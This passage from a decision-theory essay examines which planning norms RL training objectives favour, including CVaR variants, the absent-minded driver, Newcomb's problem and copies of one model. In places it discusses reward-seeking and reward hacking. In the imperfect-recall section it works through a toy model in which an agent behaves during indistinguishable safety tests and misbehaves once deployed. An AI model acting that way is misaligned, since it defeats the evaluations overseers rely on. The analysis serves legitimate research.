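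Scoring choices one at a time does not produce this result when the score is an expected value, because B ranks first both at the start and when the agent reaches the choice. An agent trained this way plans ahead but never has a reason to bind itself. Training produces a sophisticated planner that accepts a loss to bind itself only if the score isn't an average over attempts and the algorithm applies that score separately at each choice.

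### How training breaks a tie

Two norms with the same score do not usually stay equally common. Geodesic proves that when two actions tie for the highest score and a worse action exists, the ratio of the more common action to the other keeps rising throughout training. Both score equally far above the average, but the size of an action's update also depends on how often the policy takes it. The same holds if the policy chooses among internal patterns of reasoning instead of actions.

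Suppose training uses only the tree with the 1/3 risk. At first, the agent reasons like a resolute chooser in 20% of attempts and like an expected utility maximizer in 10%, and takes B either way. In the other 70%, it reasons in ways that lead it to take A. Under Geodesic's rule, without sampling noise, by the time only 1% of attempts lead to A, the resolute share will have risen to about 92.5% and the expected utility share will have fallen to about 6.5%. (This is also an original calculation.) If the agent is then offered A and B directly for the first time, it will usually take A. If the two initial shares had been swapped, it would usually take B, even though its training scores would have been identical.

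Geodesic simulates a similar case, with an aligned and a misaligned pattern that behave alike in training and differ elsewhere. The runs look the same during training, then generalize according to which pattern was more common at the start. Chance can also determine the outcome. When two equally good actions begin with equal probability, random sampling gives one an early lead, which later steps tend to enlarge. Final policies vary more when the algorithm uses small batches and large steps.

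In this model, the behavior that scores higher eventually becomes dominant even if it starts out rare, but this may take a long time. Geodesic compares an honest way of completing tasks, which works 80% of the time, with a hack that always works. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the policy learns the honest method first and moves to the hack only after much more training. A sophisticated planner that scores 0.92 when the alternative scores 0.93 could likewise persist for a long time if its norm was common at the start.

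These are toy models with a few actions and, in this case, one task. There is some evidence of similar concentration in language models. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a group of attempts at the same problem that training steps tend to strengthen or weaken together. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate, response length and accuracy, several common training methods are very likely to put almost all of the probability on one strategy. They also find that accuracy can improve and then collapse, and connect the collapse to the loss of alternative strategies.

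Their strategies are ways of solving a particular problem, not norms for planning across problems. But the result gives some reason to doubt that an agent will keep an even mixture of several norms just because they score equally well. The norm it ends up with may depend more on its earlier training on human text, or on luck, than on any advantage of the norm.

### Varied training and general norms

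An agent could also do well in both trees without following a norm, by learning one habit for direct choices and another for choices after a risk. Whether training produces a general method or a set of such habits depends partly on how many kinds of situations the training includes.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post about how training might produce reward-seeking, models this competition. A reward-seeker is an agent that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on its conclusions. In the model, the agent either reasons this way on a given attempt or relies on a task-specific skill. Training changes three quantities in each environment: how often the agent reasons about reward, how well it does when it reasons this way, and how well it does otherwise. Each approach improves faster when the agent uses it more often, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.

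In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it scores better from the start and the local skill doesn't catch up too fast, or if it starts level and improves much faster. With more environments, what the agent learns in one also helps in others. If reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do, it comes to dominate once the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

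Transfer can have a large effect. Suppose that in each environment, a general pattern gets one unit of reinforcement from training there and 0.1 units from training in each other environment. With 100 environments, the pattern gets 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 units in each, while a habit that works in only one environment gets one unit there.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which is meant to measure the training pressures that make particular traits more common. The paper tests the framework on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

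*Physics of RL* notes that its model could apply to any pattern of thought that helps in enough of the training environments. A general norm could be one. An agent that compares complete plans and carries out the best can use the same method in a new decision tree, whereas the habit of taking B after one particular signal is useless there. Varied training should therefore favor general planning methods over local habits, as long as planning improves the score and the agent can transfer it.

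Variety does not determine which general method wins, however. If each episode's score adds to an average, maximizing expected score does best everywhere, and the norms then coincide. More variety would strengthen selection against the function g, because an agent with g would meet more gambles that its attachment to certainty leads it to refuse. More variety would help separate resolute from sophisticated choice only if some agents still had preferences like g and the added environments included choices after a risk.

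A general method also has to be worth the computation it takes. One commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that if reward-seeking only draws on local skills that the agent needs anyway, training should develop those skills instead. The objection applies even more to planning norms, since comparing complete plans can take far more computation than following a habit. Another commenter observed that arithmetic also generalizes well but has nothing to do with reward-seeking, so we can't tell what kind of pattern an agent has learned just because it works in many environments. For example, copying suggested answers was general in one sense, since the language model could do it on any question with a suggestion, but it was a shortcut that failed whenever the suggestion was wrong.

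Seeking reward is also different from planning ahead. A commenter on *Physics of RL* distinguished whether an agent plans with foresight from whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. An agent can do either without the other, so evidence that training produces reward-seekers would not show whether they are naive, resolute or sophisticated.

The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of the model o3, from different stages of one training run, that their graders wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the graders wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The models and training runs differ in many ways, so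 the Olmo result doesn't refute the prediction about variety. A direct test would vary the number of environments while keeping the model and the amount of training fixed. To test planning norms as well, it would have to include decision trees in which those norms lead to different choices.

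## Training on risk-sensitive objectives

The designers of a trading agent may care more about its worst years than about its average profit. If they train it to maximize its average score over attempts, the dynamic choice norms lead to the same choices. If they instead train it on an objective that gives more weight to the worst years, the norms can lead to different choices. Which norm the agent learns then depends on the point in the sequence of choices from which the training algorithm measures risk.

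A widely used objective of this kind is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average of the worst outcomes up to a set fraction α. If α is 0.1, only the worst tenth counts. Suppose a gamble has a 5% chance of losing 10 and otherwise changes nothing. Half of its worst tenth is a loss of 10 and the other half is 0, so its CVaR is −5. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome. (Finance papers often quote 1 − α instead, so "CVaR at 95%" means the average of the worst 5%.)

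### Three versions of one objective

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, compare three ways of applying CVaR to a series of choices. In their example, an agent can quit at once and lose 4, or continue:

```
first choice
 ├─ quit: −4
 └─ continue ── chance event
                 ├─ 9/10 ── 2
                 └─ 1/10 ── second choice
                             ├─ gamble: 9/10 chance of 1, 1/10 chance of −2
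                             └─ play safe: 0
```

Let α be 0.1. At the start, the worst tenth of the agent's possible outcomes are those where it reaches the second choice. Planning to gamble there has a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, while planning to play safe has a CVaR of 0. But once the agent reaches the second choice, the worst tenth of the gamble is a loss of 2, so playing safe has the higher CVaR.

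- Under *fixed* CVaR, the agent applies the same α at every choice to everything still ahead. It plans to gamble, then plays safe.
- Under *precommitted* CVaR, the agent measures risk only from the start. It plans to gamble and does.
- Under *nested* CVaR, the agent works backward, replacing each later position with a single number, its CVaR, and then taking the CVaR of those numbers. It plans to play safe and does.

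To show how cautious the nested version can be, Gagne and Dayan add a remote danger. Whatever the agent does at the second choice, it has a 1/10 chance of reaching a further chance event, which has a 1/10 chance of leading to another, which has a 1/10 chance of losing 5. From the start, the probability of this loss is one in 10,000. But the worst tenth of outcomes at the last chance event is a loss of 5, so nested CVaR values that event at −5. The worst tenth at the event before it is reaching the last one, so that event is also valued at −5, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore quits and takes a sure loss of 4, although continuing has a 9/10 chance of gaining 2. The remote danger hardly matters under the other two versions, because it lowers the CVaR of continuing and then playing safe, measured from the start, only from 0 to −0.005.

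### How the versions match the norms

The agent that plans to gamble and then plays safe is a naive chooser. An agent that applies a fixed α at every choice and correctly predicts what it will do later is a sophisticated planner. In the original tree, both continue and then play safe. They would choose differently if the first choice also offered a sure 0.5, which only the sophisticated planner would take.

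The precommitted agent behaves like a resolute chooser.

Nested CVaR has no exact counterpart among the norms. The agent satisfies separability and never reverses its plans, like an updating expected utility maximizer, but the timing of chance events affects its choices, which violates consequentialism in Hammond's sense. If a single draw with the same overall odds replaced the series of chance events, the agent would value continuing at −0.005 and would not quit. A sophisticated planner also avoids plans that it won't carry out, but it judges plans by their overall odds, so it would not accept a loss of 4 to avoid the remote danger.

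### Scoring whole episodes

Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive training methods for a broad class of risk measures. For the CVaR of an episode's total reward, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Run the current policy for many episodes and add up the rewards in each.
2. Find the cutoff that separates the worst fraction α of the totals from the rest.
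3. Ignore the episodes above the cutoff.
4. In each remaining episode, make the agent's actions less likely, in proportion to how far the total fell below the cutoff.

Suppose the agent continues in 10,000 episodes and gambles half the time when it reaches the second choice. About 9,000 episodes end with 2, and the other 1,000 make up the worst tenth. The cutoff is 1. Gambling falls short of the cutoff by 3 one time in ten and otherwise does not fall short, so its average shortfall is 0.3. Playing safe always falls short by 1. Step 4 therefore pushes harder against playing safe, and the policy moves toward gambling.

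Suppose the designers start every episode at the second choice instead. The worst 1,000 of 10,000 episodes are then about 500 gambles that lost 2 and 500 episodes in which the agent played safe. The cutoff is 0, so only the lost gambles fall below it, and the agent learns to play safe. The algorithm is the same in both cases and doesn't represent a plan or a norm. It finds the precommitted policy because it compares whole episodes, and the designers set the standpoint by deciding where an episode begins. *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization* (2026), which trains a network on a whole-horizon objective based on the mean and CVaR, describes the learned policy as a precommitment solution that may not be time-consistent.

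Tamar and colleagues aim only for a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best overall. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) confirms that only the worst fraction of sampled episodes contributes to this kind of update, so their method learns nothing from most of its data. The best policy, like Skalse and Abate's resolute policies, may also need a record of the episode so far.

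### Building values up from later steps

Many reinforcement learning methods don't rely on an episode's total. They train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each position from its own estimates for the positions that could come next. The policy then learns to take actions that lead to highly valued positions. For expected values this gives the same answer as scoring whole episodes, because the average of the later averages is the overall average. But the CVaR of the later CVaRs is not the overall CVaR. A critic that passes back one number for each position therefore learns the nested version:

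V(x) = r(x) + γ × CVaR_α[V(x′)],

where r(x) is the reward at position x, γ is the discount factor and x′ is the next position. Tamar and colleagues give a training method based on an equation of this form. In the tree with the remote danger, the critic would assign −5 to the last chance event and pass that number back to the start. Each estimate depends only on what lies ahead, so the best action at a position is the same however the agent got there. The policy is therefore time-consistent.

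The drawback is that caution compounds over time. Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes an agent that has a 5% chance of dying at each step and gets a reward of 1 if it survives to the end. With α at 0.1, the agent considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step. Death makes up half of that tenth, so the agent acts as if it had a 50% chance of dying at each step. It values a reward ten steps away at about 0.001, although it has about a 60% chance of surviving that long. Each extra step reduces the value by the same proportion, as in exponential discounting.

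An algorithm can avoid this compounding by passing back the whole distribution of later totals and applying CVaR to it at each choice. If the distribution reflects what the agent will actually do later, this trains a sophisticated planner. So when a method builds values up from later steps, the norm it favors depends on what it passes back.

### Carrying out a precommitted policy

An agent can carry out a precommitted policy without storing a plan if it adjusts α as it goes. In Gagne and Dayan's tree, α rises from 0.1 to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice. Every outcome still possible at that point was in the worst tenth at the start, so the agent should now maximize the plain average, which is 0.7 if it gambles and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance event instead gives a reward of 2, α falls to 0. The two new values of α, weighted by their probabilities, still average 0.1.

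Good luck therefore makes the agent more cautious. In the survival example, an agent that starts with α at 0.3 lowers it to 0.26 after surviving one step and to 0.22 after two. This adjustment is close to Machina's rule, which adds the branches that didn't happen back to each option before ranking it. With CVaR as the initial ranking, Machina's rule also gives gambling a value of 0.7 and playing safe a value of 0 at the second choice.

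Gagne and Dayan simulate this in a small grid. The agent starts at the top left and gains 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left, and loses 15 for falling off the bottom. Each move may knock it downward, and a move right is twice as likely to do so as a move left. With α at 0.18, the precommitted agent always heads right, even after it reaches the bottom row, though it would have headed left if it had started there with the same α. The agent with fixed α sets off to the right but turns back after being knocked down, and the nested agent heads left from the beginning.

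A running total of rewards can replace the changing α. The CVaR of a total Z is the highest value, over all thresholds b, of

b − E[max(b − Z, 0)]/α.

For any b, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below b, which is an expected utility problem. Ordinary backward induction solves it if the algorithm counts the reward so far as part of the agent's position. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this approach. Within one tree, a precommitted agent therefore behaves like an updating expected utility maximizer whose utility stops rising at b. In the example, b can be 1, but it would be 0 if the tree began at the second choice.

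Adjusting α works better for carrying out a known policy than for finding one. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that popular algorithms that treat α as part of the agent's position can miss the best CVaR policy, however finely they divide the range of α. In an example from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), agents that start with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same position with α at 0.5, but each needs a different action there.

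A policy alone also does not show whether an agent is keeping to a plan. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts from a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs risk measures for each stage that make that policy time-consistent. An observer could attribute the same behavior to a resolute chooser or to an agent whose attitude to risk changes with its history.

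### Hedging under two objectives

Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained agents on whole-episode and nested CVaR for the same task. Each agent has sold a one-year option on a basket of four bank stocks, for about $12, and trades the stocks every day to limit its losses. The prices come from a simulator fitted to ten years of market data. One agent minimized the CVaR of its total loss for the year. Six others minimized nested CVaR and differed only in the function used to train their critics. Zhang and Godin tested the agents on 10,000 simulated price paths. These are the results, in dollars, for agents trained on the worst 5% of outcomes:

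| Measure | Whole-episode agent | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit over the year | 0.2 | about −1.1 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 2.6 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Average of worst 5% of losses, one-year option | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| Average of worst 5% of losses, two-month option | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

The whole-episode agent does better over the year it trained for. It holds more stock, and Zhang and Godin explain that the expected gains reduce its final losses. The last row shows the results when the same agents are given an option with only two months to run, which is like starting them partway through the tree. The nested agents then do better because they learned to control risk from every position.

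Each objective therefore produces agents that do well by its own measure, but only if training succeeds. When Zhang and Godin trained agents on the worst 1% of outcomes, four of the six nested agents had smaller losses in the worst 1% of years than the agent trained directly on that measure. They suggest that such rare outcomes gave the directly trained agent too few useful samples. Nested training also tended to diverge unless each day had its own critic and the critics were trained in stages from the last day backward, with adjustments to keep their estimates small.

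The comparison may also understate what a precommitted policy can achieve, because the best whole-year policy may depend on earlier gains and losses, and the agents' inputs didn't include their cash balance. This omission doesn't matter under nested CVaR.

### Training a sophisticated planner

Nested CVaR achieves consistency by changing the objective. An agent that keeps the original objective and plans around its own later choices needs an *equilibrium* policy, which Skalse and Abate call sophisticated. Training can't find such a policy just by raising a single score, because the standard for judging each move changes from one decision point to the next.

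Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that earlier reinforcement learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting were mostly designed to find precommitted policies. Their procedure evaluates the current policy from every standpoint, replaces each choice with a slightly randomized best reply to later choices, and repeats. They prove that it converges quickly if the agent discounts the future strongly enough. With weak discounting, it may not converge. In a two-state example, it alternates forever between two policies, although only one equilibrium exists.

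Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, split the task into two stages. The algorithm first holds its predictions of later behavior fixed and improves the policy on an ordinary time-consistent problem, with the reward modified to account for those predictions. It then updates the predictions to match the new policy, and repeats both stages. In two portfolio problems, the learned policies came close to the theoretical equilibria. In one of these problems, results varied more from run to run without exponential discounting than with it.

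Foresight can be worth this trouble. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) compares sophisticated and naive strategies for a government that manages its debt. Each administration wants the final debt to be close to the level it inherited, so the target keeps moving. A naive government plans as if its current target will last, while a sophisticated one anticipates the changes. Judged from the start, the sophisticated strategy performs better whenever missing the target carries a penalty, and the gap widens as the penalty grows. The result comes from one model, in which plans change because the target moves, not because of an attitude to risk. It gives designers a reason to build in foresight, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find the equilibrium.

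### From design choices to language models

| What training maximizes | Policy it favors | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode score | Best on average | Updating expected utility maximizer, though the norms coincide |
| CVaR of whole episodes, with history visible | Precommitted | Resolute chooser or Machina's agent |
| CVaR at each choice, given what the agent will actually do later | Equilibrium | Sophisticated planner |
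| CVaR at each choice, assuming the agent will complete its current plan | Fixed, with reversals | Naive chooser |
| CVaR of the next positions' values | Nested | No exact match |

Language model training mostly fits the first row. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the standard objective in training from human feedback is average performance. GRPO, a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which studies models that generate text by gradually revealing it, notes that ordinary GRPO gives every decision in a response the same credit. Equal credit would favor precommitted policies if the objective were CVaR, but it doesn't favor any of the norms when the objective is an average.

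Researchers have also tried risk-averse objectives. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning* describes one approach, which takes the CVaR of the scores for each prompt and averages the results over prompts. Each prompt is then a separate tree with its own starting point, the arrangement that favored the resolute chooser when the score was a g-value. A language model can usually see the whole transcript so far, so it has the history that a precommitted policy may need. Estimating the tail is harder, because if training samples eight responses per prompt, the worst tenth is less than one response.

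Some risk-sensitive objectives still don't separate the norms. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts GRPO to an objective based on the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets the attitude to risk. For any one prompt, this is expected utility with an exponential utility function. Rewards already received multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. CVaR is different because its cutoff moves when the policy changes, which *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) identifies as the reason CVaR is not linear in the policy's probabilities.

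Scoring responses as right or wrong also removes most of the difference. If a response can score only 1 or 0, its CVaR depends only on the chance of success and never falls when that chance rises. So the continuation most likely to succeed is among the best, whatever came before. This holds even if the algorithm measures risk separately at each step, as *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* proposes.

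Even with graded scores, if a given answer to a question always gets the same score, the only chance involved is the model's own sampling. A model that always gives the best response therefore has no bad tail to avoid. CVaR training could separate the norms in longer agent tasks, such as managing a budget or trading on a market, where the environment is unpredictable and results vary by degree.

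## Forgetting, prediction and many copies

Training on an average score gives an agent with ordinary preferences no reason to depart from its plan, but only if the agent remembers what it has seen, nothing in its environment reacts to its policy, and no other copies share its outcomes. When one of these conditions fails, the policy that is best *ex ante* can differ from the choice that looks best when the agent has to choose, even if the agent maximizes expected utility.

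### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning the trip home. Home is at the second exit from the highway and has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. Missing both exits means a night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver knows that when they reach one, they won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

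The driver can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because any instruction applies to both. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, but randomizing does better. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that an expected utility maximizer can gain by randomizing only if it may face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

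Now suppose the driver reaches an intersection and reconsiders. Over many trips under this plan, the driver reaches the first intersection every time and the second two thirds of the time, so 60% of visits are to the first. If the driver now switches to continuing with probability q, here and at any later intersection, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, so the driver wants to change the plan, even though their tastes are the same and they knew in the bar that they would reach an intersection. The only plan the driver would keep after this kind of reconsideration is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

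Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox, although planning and acting involve different considerations. The conflict disappears if the driver considers changing only the present choice and assumes that the other choice will follow the plan. Continuing at the first intersection is then worth 2, because the driver later has a 2/3 chance of getting 1 and a 1/3 chance of getting 4. Exiting there is worth 0. At the second intersection, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. If the first intersection has a weight of 60% and the second 40%, continuing and exiting both average 1.6, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also find that the best plan is consistent if the driver consists of separate selves who act independently.

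*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) discusses two ways of reasoning that support the best plan. The reasoning just given follows *causal decision theory*, which considers only what the present choice causes. The other follows *evidential decision theory*, which treats the choice at one intersection as a sign of the choice at the other, so that both change together. To support the best plan, it must be paired with beliefs that don't give a trip extra weight for containing two intersections. The driver who wants to switch to 1/3 gives such trips extra weight and also changes both choices together, which counts the second intersection twice.

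### Training when an observation recurs

A network without memory receives the same input at both intersections, so it has a single probability p of continuing. Policy-gradient training, which makes high-scoring actions more likely, adds up the advantage of continuing at each intersection. At the first, continuing beats exiting by 4 − 3p on average. The network reaches the second with probability p, and continuing there loses 3. The total is

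(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of the expected payoff. Training therefore raises p when it is below 2/3 and lowers it when it is above. The network learns the best plan without forming any belief about which intersection it has reached.

Training doesn't always find the best plan. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the policies satisfying the usual first-order conditions for a maximum are exactly those that a causal reasoner would not change at any single visit. The best plan is always one of them, but there may be others. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2, so that always continuing is best. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p². Its slope, 4p − 1, is negative when p is below 1/4, so a network that starts there learns to exit every time and gets 1. A causal reasoner would not change that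 policy, because continuing at just one intersection would only lead to the exit worth 0.

Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 61 problems. An exact solver finished only on small ones. In the small problems the paper reports in detail, gradient-based methods reached the same optimum as the solver. In a random problem with about 42,000 nodes, however, plain gradient descent reached a value of 0.55, while the solver found a plan worth 0.69 before running out of time.

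Some of their problems model safety tests that an agent can't distinguish from deployment. In one, an agent gets 10 if it misbehaves once deployed and 1 if it behaves. Before deployment, the tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves, a second one with the same probability. An agent that misbehaves in a simulation gets nothing. If it behaves with probability g, its expected payoff is

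(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g),

where the first factor is its chance of being deployed. Always misbehaving is worth 2, and always behaving is worth 1. The agent does best by behaving about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. If it knew that it had been deployed, it would always misbehave.

### When the environment predicts the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes adds $1,000. But an agent that could choose its policy before the prediction would choose to take only the opaque box, because the predictor would then fill it.

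Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a version in which the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. Taking one box therefore averages 10q, and taking both averages 10q + 5. The policy as a whole averages

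q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

so always taking one box is best and scores 10.

A value-based learner estimates the average reward of each action and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. If it takes one box 90% of the time, it finds that taking one box averages 9 and taking both averages 14, so it shifts toward taking both. The predictor then fills the box less often and the two averages fall, but the gap of 5 remains. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and scores 5.

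Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually picks the action it estimates to be best almost every time, it can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, one that only takes actions that are optimal given the policy itself. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. The estimates must become accurate because a learner that stops exploring early may keep taking one box without discovering that taking both would pay more. In other problems, a learner may never settle on any policy. Ratifiable policies can be the best available. In a game where the learner chooses between two cities to hide from a predictor, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough reliably found the best probabilities for choosing each city.

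The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. They treat it the same either way, so a comparison of the two styles may favor careful driving. But if a whole fleet becomes careful and other drivers learn this, they may start cutting its cars off.

Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work, but the same payoffs are enough to work out their effect. Raising q slightly changes the average score in two ways. The agent takes one box more often at the current rewards, which contributes 10q − (10q + 5) = −5 to the slope. The predictor also fills the box more often, which contributes +10, so the true slope is +5. An ordinary policy gradient includes only the −5 because it ignores how the rewards depend on the policy. It therefore trains the agent to take both boxes,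 even though this lowers the average score.

The problem arises only when the predictor responds to the agent's policy and not to the particular action. Suppose instead that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each choice, even when the agent randomizes. Taking one box then earns $990,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000, so either kind of learner would learn to take one box.

Training can also include the predictor's response if the predictor simulates the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if it is the real agent. Taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more on average than taking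 both, even under causal decision theory. The paper extends this approach to many other predictors, but shows that it can fail when a prediction jumps as the policy changes.

Training can do the equivalent by treating the simulated choice as one of the agent's own actions and crediting it with the reward it leads to. Taking one box then contributes +10 to the gradient in the simulation and −5 in reality, which gives the correct slope. The problem now resembles the absent-minded driver's, because one policy acts at two points it can't tell apart.

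Selection among whole models doesn't need this correction. Suppose developers train several models, let the predictor respond to each, and keep the model with the highest average score. A model that always takes one box scores 10 and beats a model that always takes both. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work, learners that assign values to policies instead of actions generally settle on the policy with the highest expected score.

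This kind of selection works only if the predictor distinguishes the candidates. If a company tests a new driving policy in cars that look like the old ones, other drivers react to the old policy's reputation. It also needs a candidate that takes one box, but ordinary gradient training pushes every candidate away from doing so. Selecting the best of a few finished models may therefore have less influence than the many training steps that produced them.

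### Updateless choice

An *updateless* agent adopts the best overall policy by design. *Updateless decision theory*, an entry on LessWrong, credits the idea to Wei Dai and defines the optimal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by its prior beliefs. When the agent observes something, it follows that policy instead of optimizing again from its new position. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and continues with probability 2/3 on the highway.

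*Counterfactual mugging* shows how far this can go. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs $100. An updating expected utility maximizer refuses, while an updateless agent pays.

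A resolute chooser also pays if it planned to before the toss, but refuses if it first hears about the game after the coin lands tails. The updateless agent pays in both cases, because it follows the policy that would have been best before the toss, whether or not it had adopted that policy.

McClennen's defense of resoluteness doesn't justify paying even if the agent did make a plan. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that he requires a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it. The plan to take gamble B met this test because it saved the agent the seller's fee in every case. After tails, the agent has gained nothing from being disposed to pay, because it would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

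The two norms also address different problems. McClennen defends resolute choice for agents whose preferences violate independence, while an updateless agent can maximize expected utility from the start. If an updateless agent remembers everything and nothing predicts its policy, it acts the same way as an updating expected utility maximizer, except when options are tied. It needs to violate separability only in cases such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

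An obvious objection is that the agent pays for the sake of a possibility it now knows is false. The case for paying also depends on the agent's prior. An agent that started with unreasonable beliefs about which predictors it might meet could keep paying for benefits it never had a real chance of receiving.

One response is that the two approaches don't conflict, because updateless choice is about which policy is best and updating is about which action is best. *coherent care*, a LessWrong post, attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, finds a similar one in William MacAskill's work, and argues against it. Whichever view is right, a training algorithm has to score either policies or actions, and the choice can change what the agent learns. In counterfactual mugging, the average score rises by $4,950 as the probability of paying goes from 0 to 1. But an ordinary policy gradient reflects only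 the $50 average cost of paying, so it trains the agent to refuse.

### Copies that share the same luck

Developers often run many copies of one model. Tewolde and colleagues suggest treating them as a single forgetful agent, because no copy has access to the others' observations. Their example is a recommendation system on many phones that can't communicate for a day. If every copy shows the same content, the developers learn little about what users like, so the copies should randomize what they show.

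*Alignment by Socialization* studies how selection acts on such copies. In each generation, every copy in a lineage faces the same state. The state rewards completing a task 80% of the time and following a rule of conduct 20% of the time. A copy that takes the rewarded action leaves m copies, and any other copy leaves none. If a share f of the copies pursues the task and the task is rewarded with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

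log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) to zero gives f = p. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies pursue the task, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. With m equal to 2, the growth rates work out as follows:

| Share pursuing the task | Each copy's chance of success | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
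| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out, after 5 generations on average |

After 50 generations, a lineage that puts 95% of its copies on the task will typically be about a thousandth the size of the best lineage. The average population over all possible histories is still largest for a lineage that pursues the task every time. It grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation, against 1.36 for the 80% mixture. But that average comes entirely from histories in which the state never rewards conduct, and these become rarer with each generation.

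Updating doesn't cause this conflict. Even before learning anything, a copy that cared only about its own success would prefer a policy of always pursuing the task. The mixture is best for the lineage's growth, so selection for growth can favor a policy that gives each copy a lower average reward.

The result depends heavily on the copies sharing the same state. If each copy faces its own independent state, a large lineage already spreads its risk and grows fastest by always pursuing the task. If the state is common half the time and independent otherwise, the best share of copies pursuing the task is about 88%. The result also requires a severe penalty for a wrong choice. If copies that wrongly pursue the task leave 10% as many copies as successful ones, the best share rises to about 89%, and at 20% or more it reaches 100%. The formula also assumes a population large enough for the shares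 to be exact, whereas a small lineage could lose every copy by chance.

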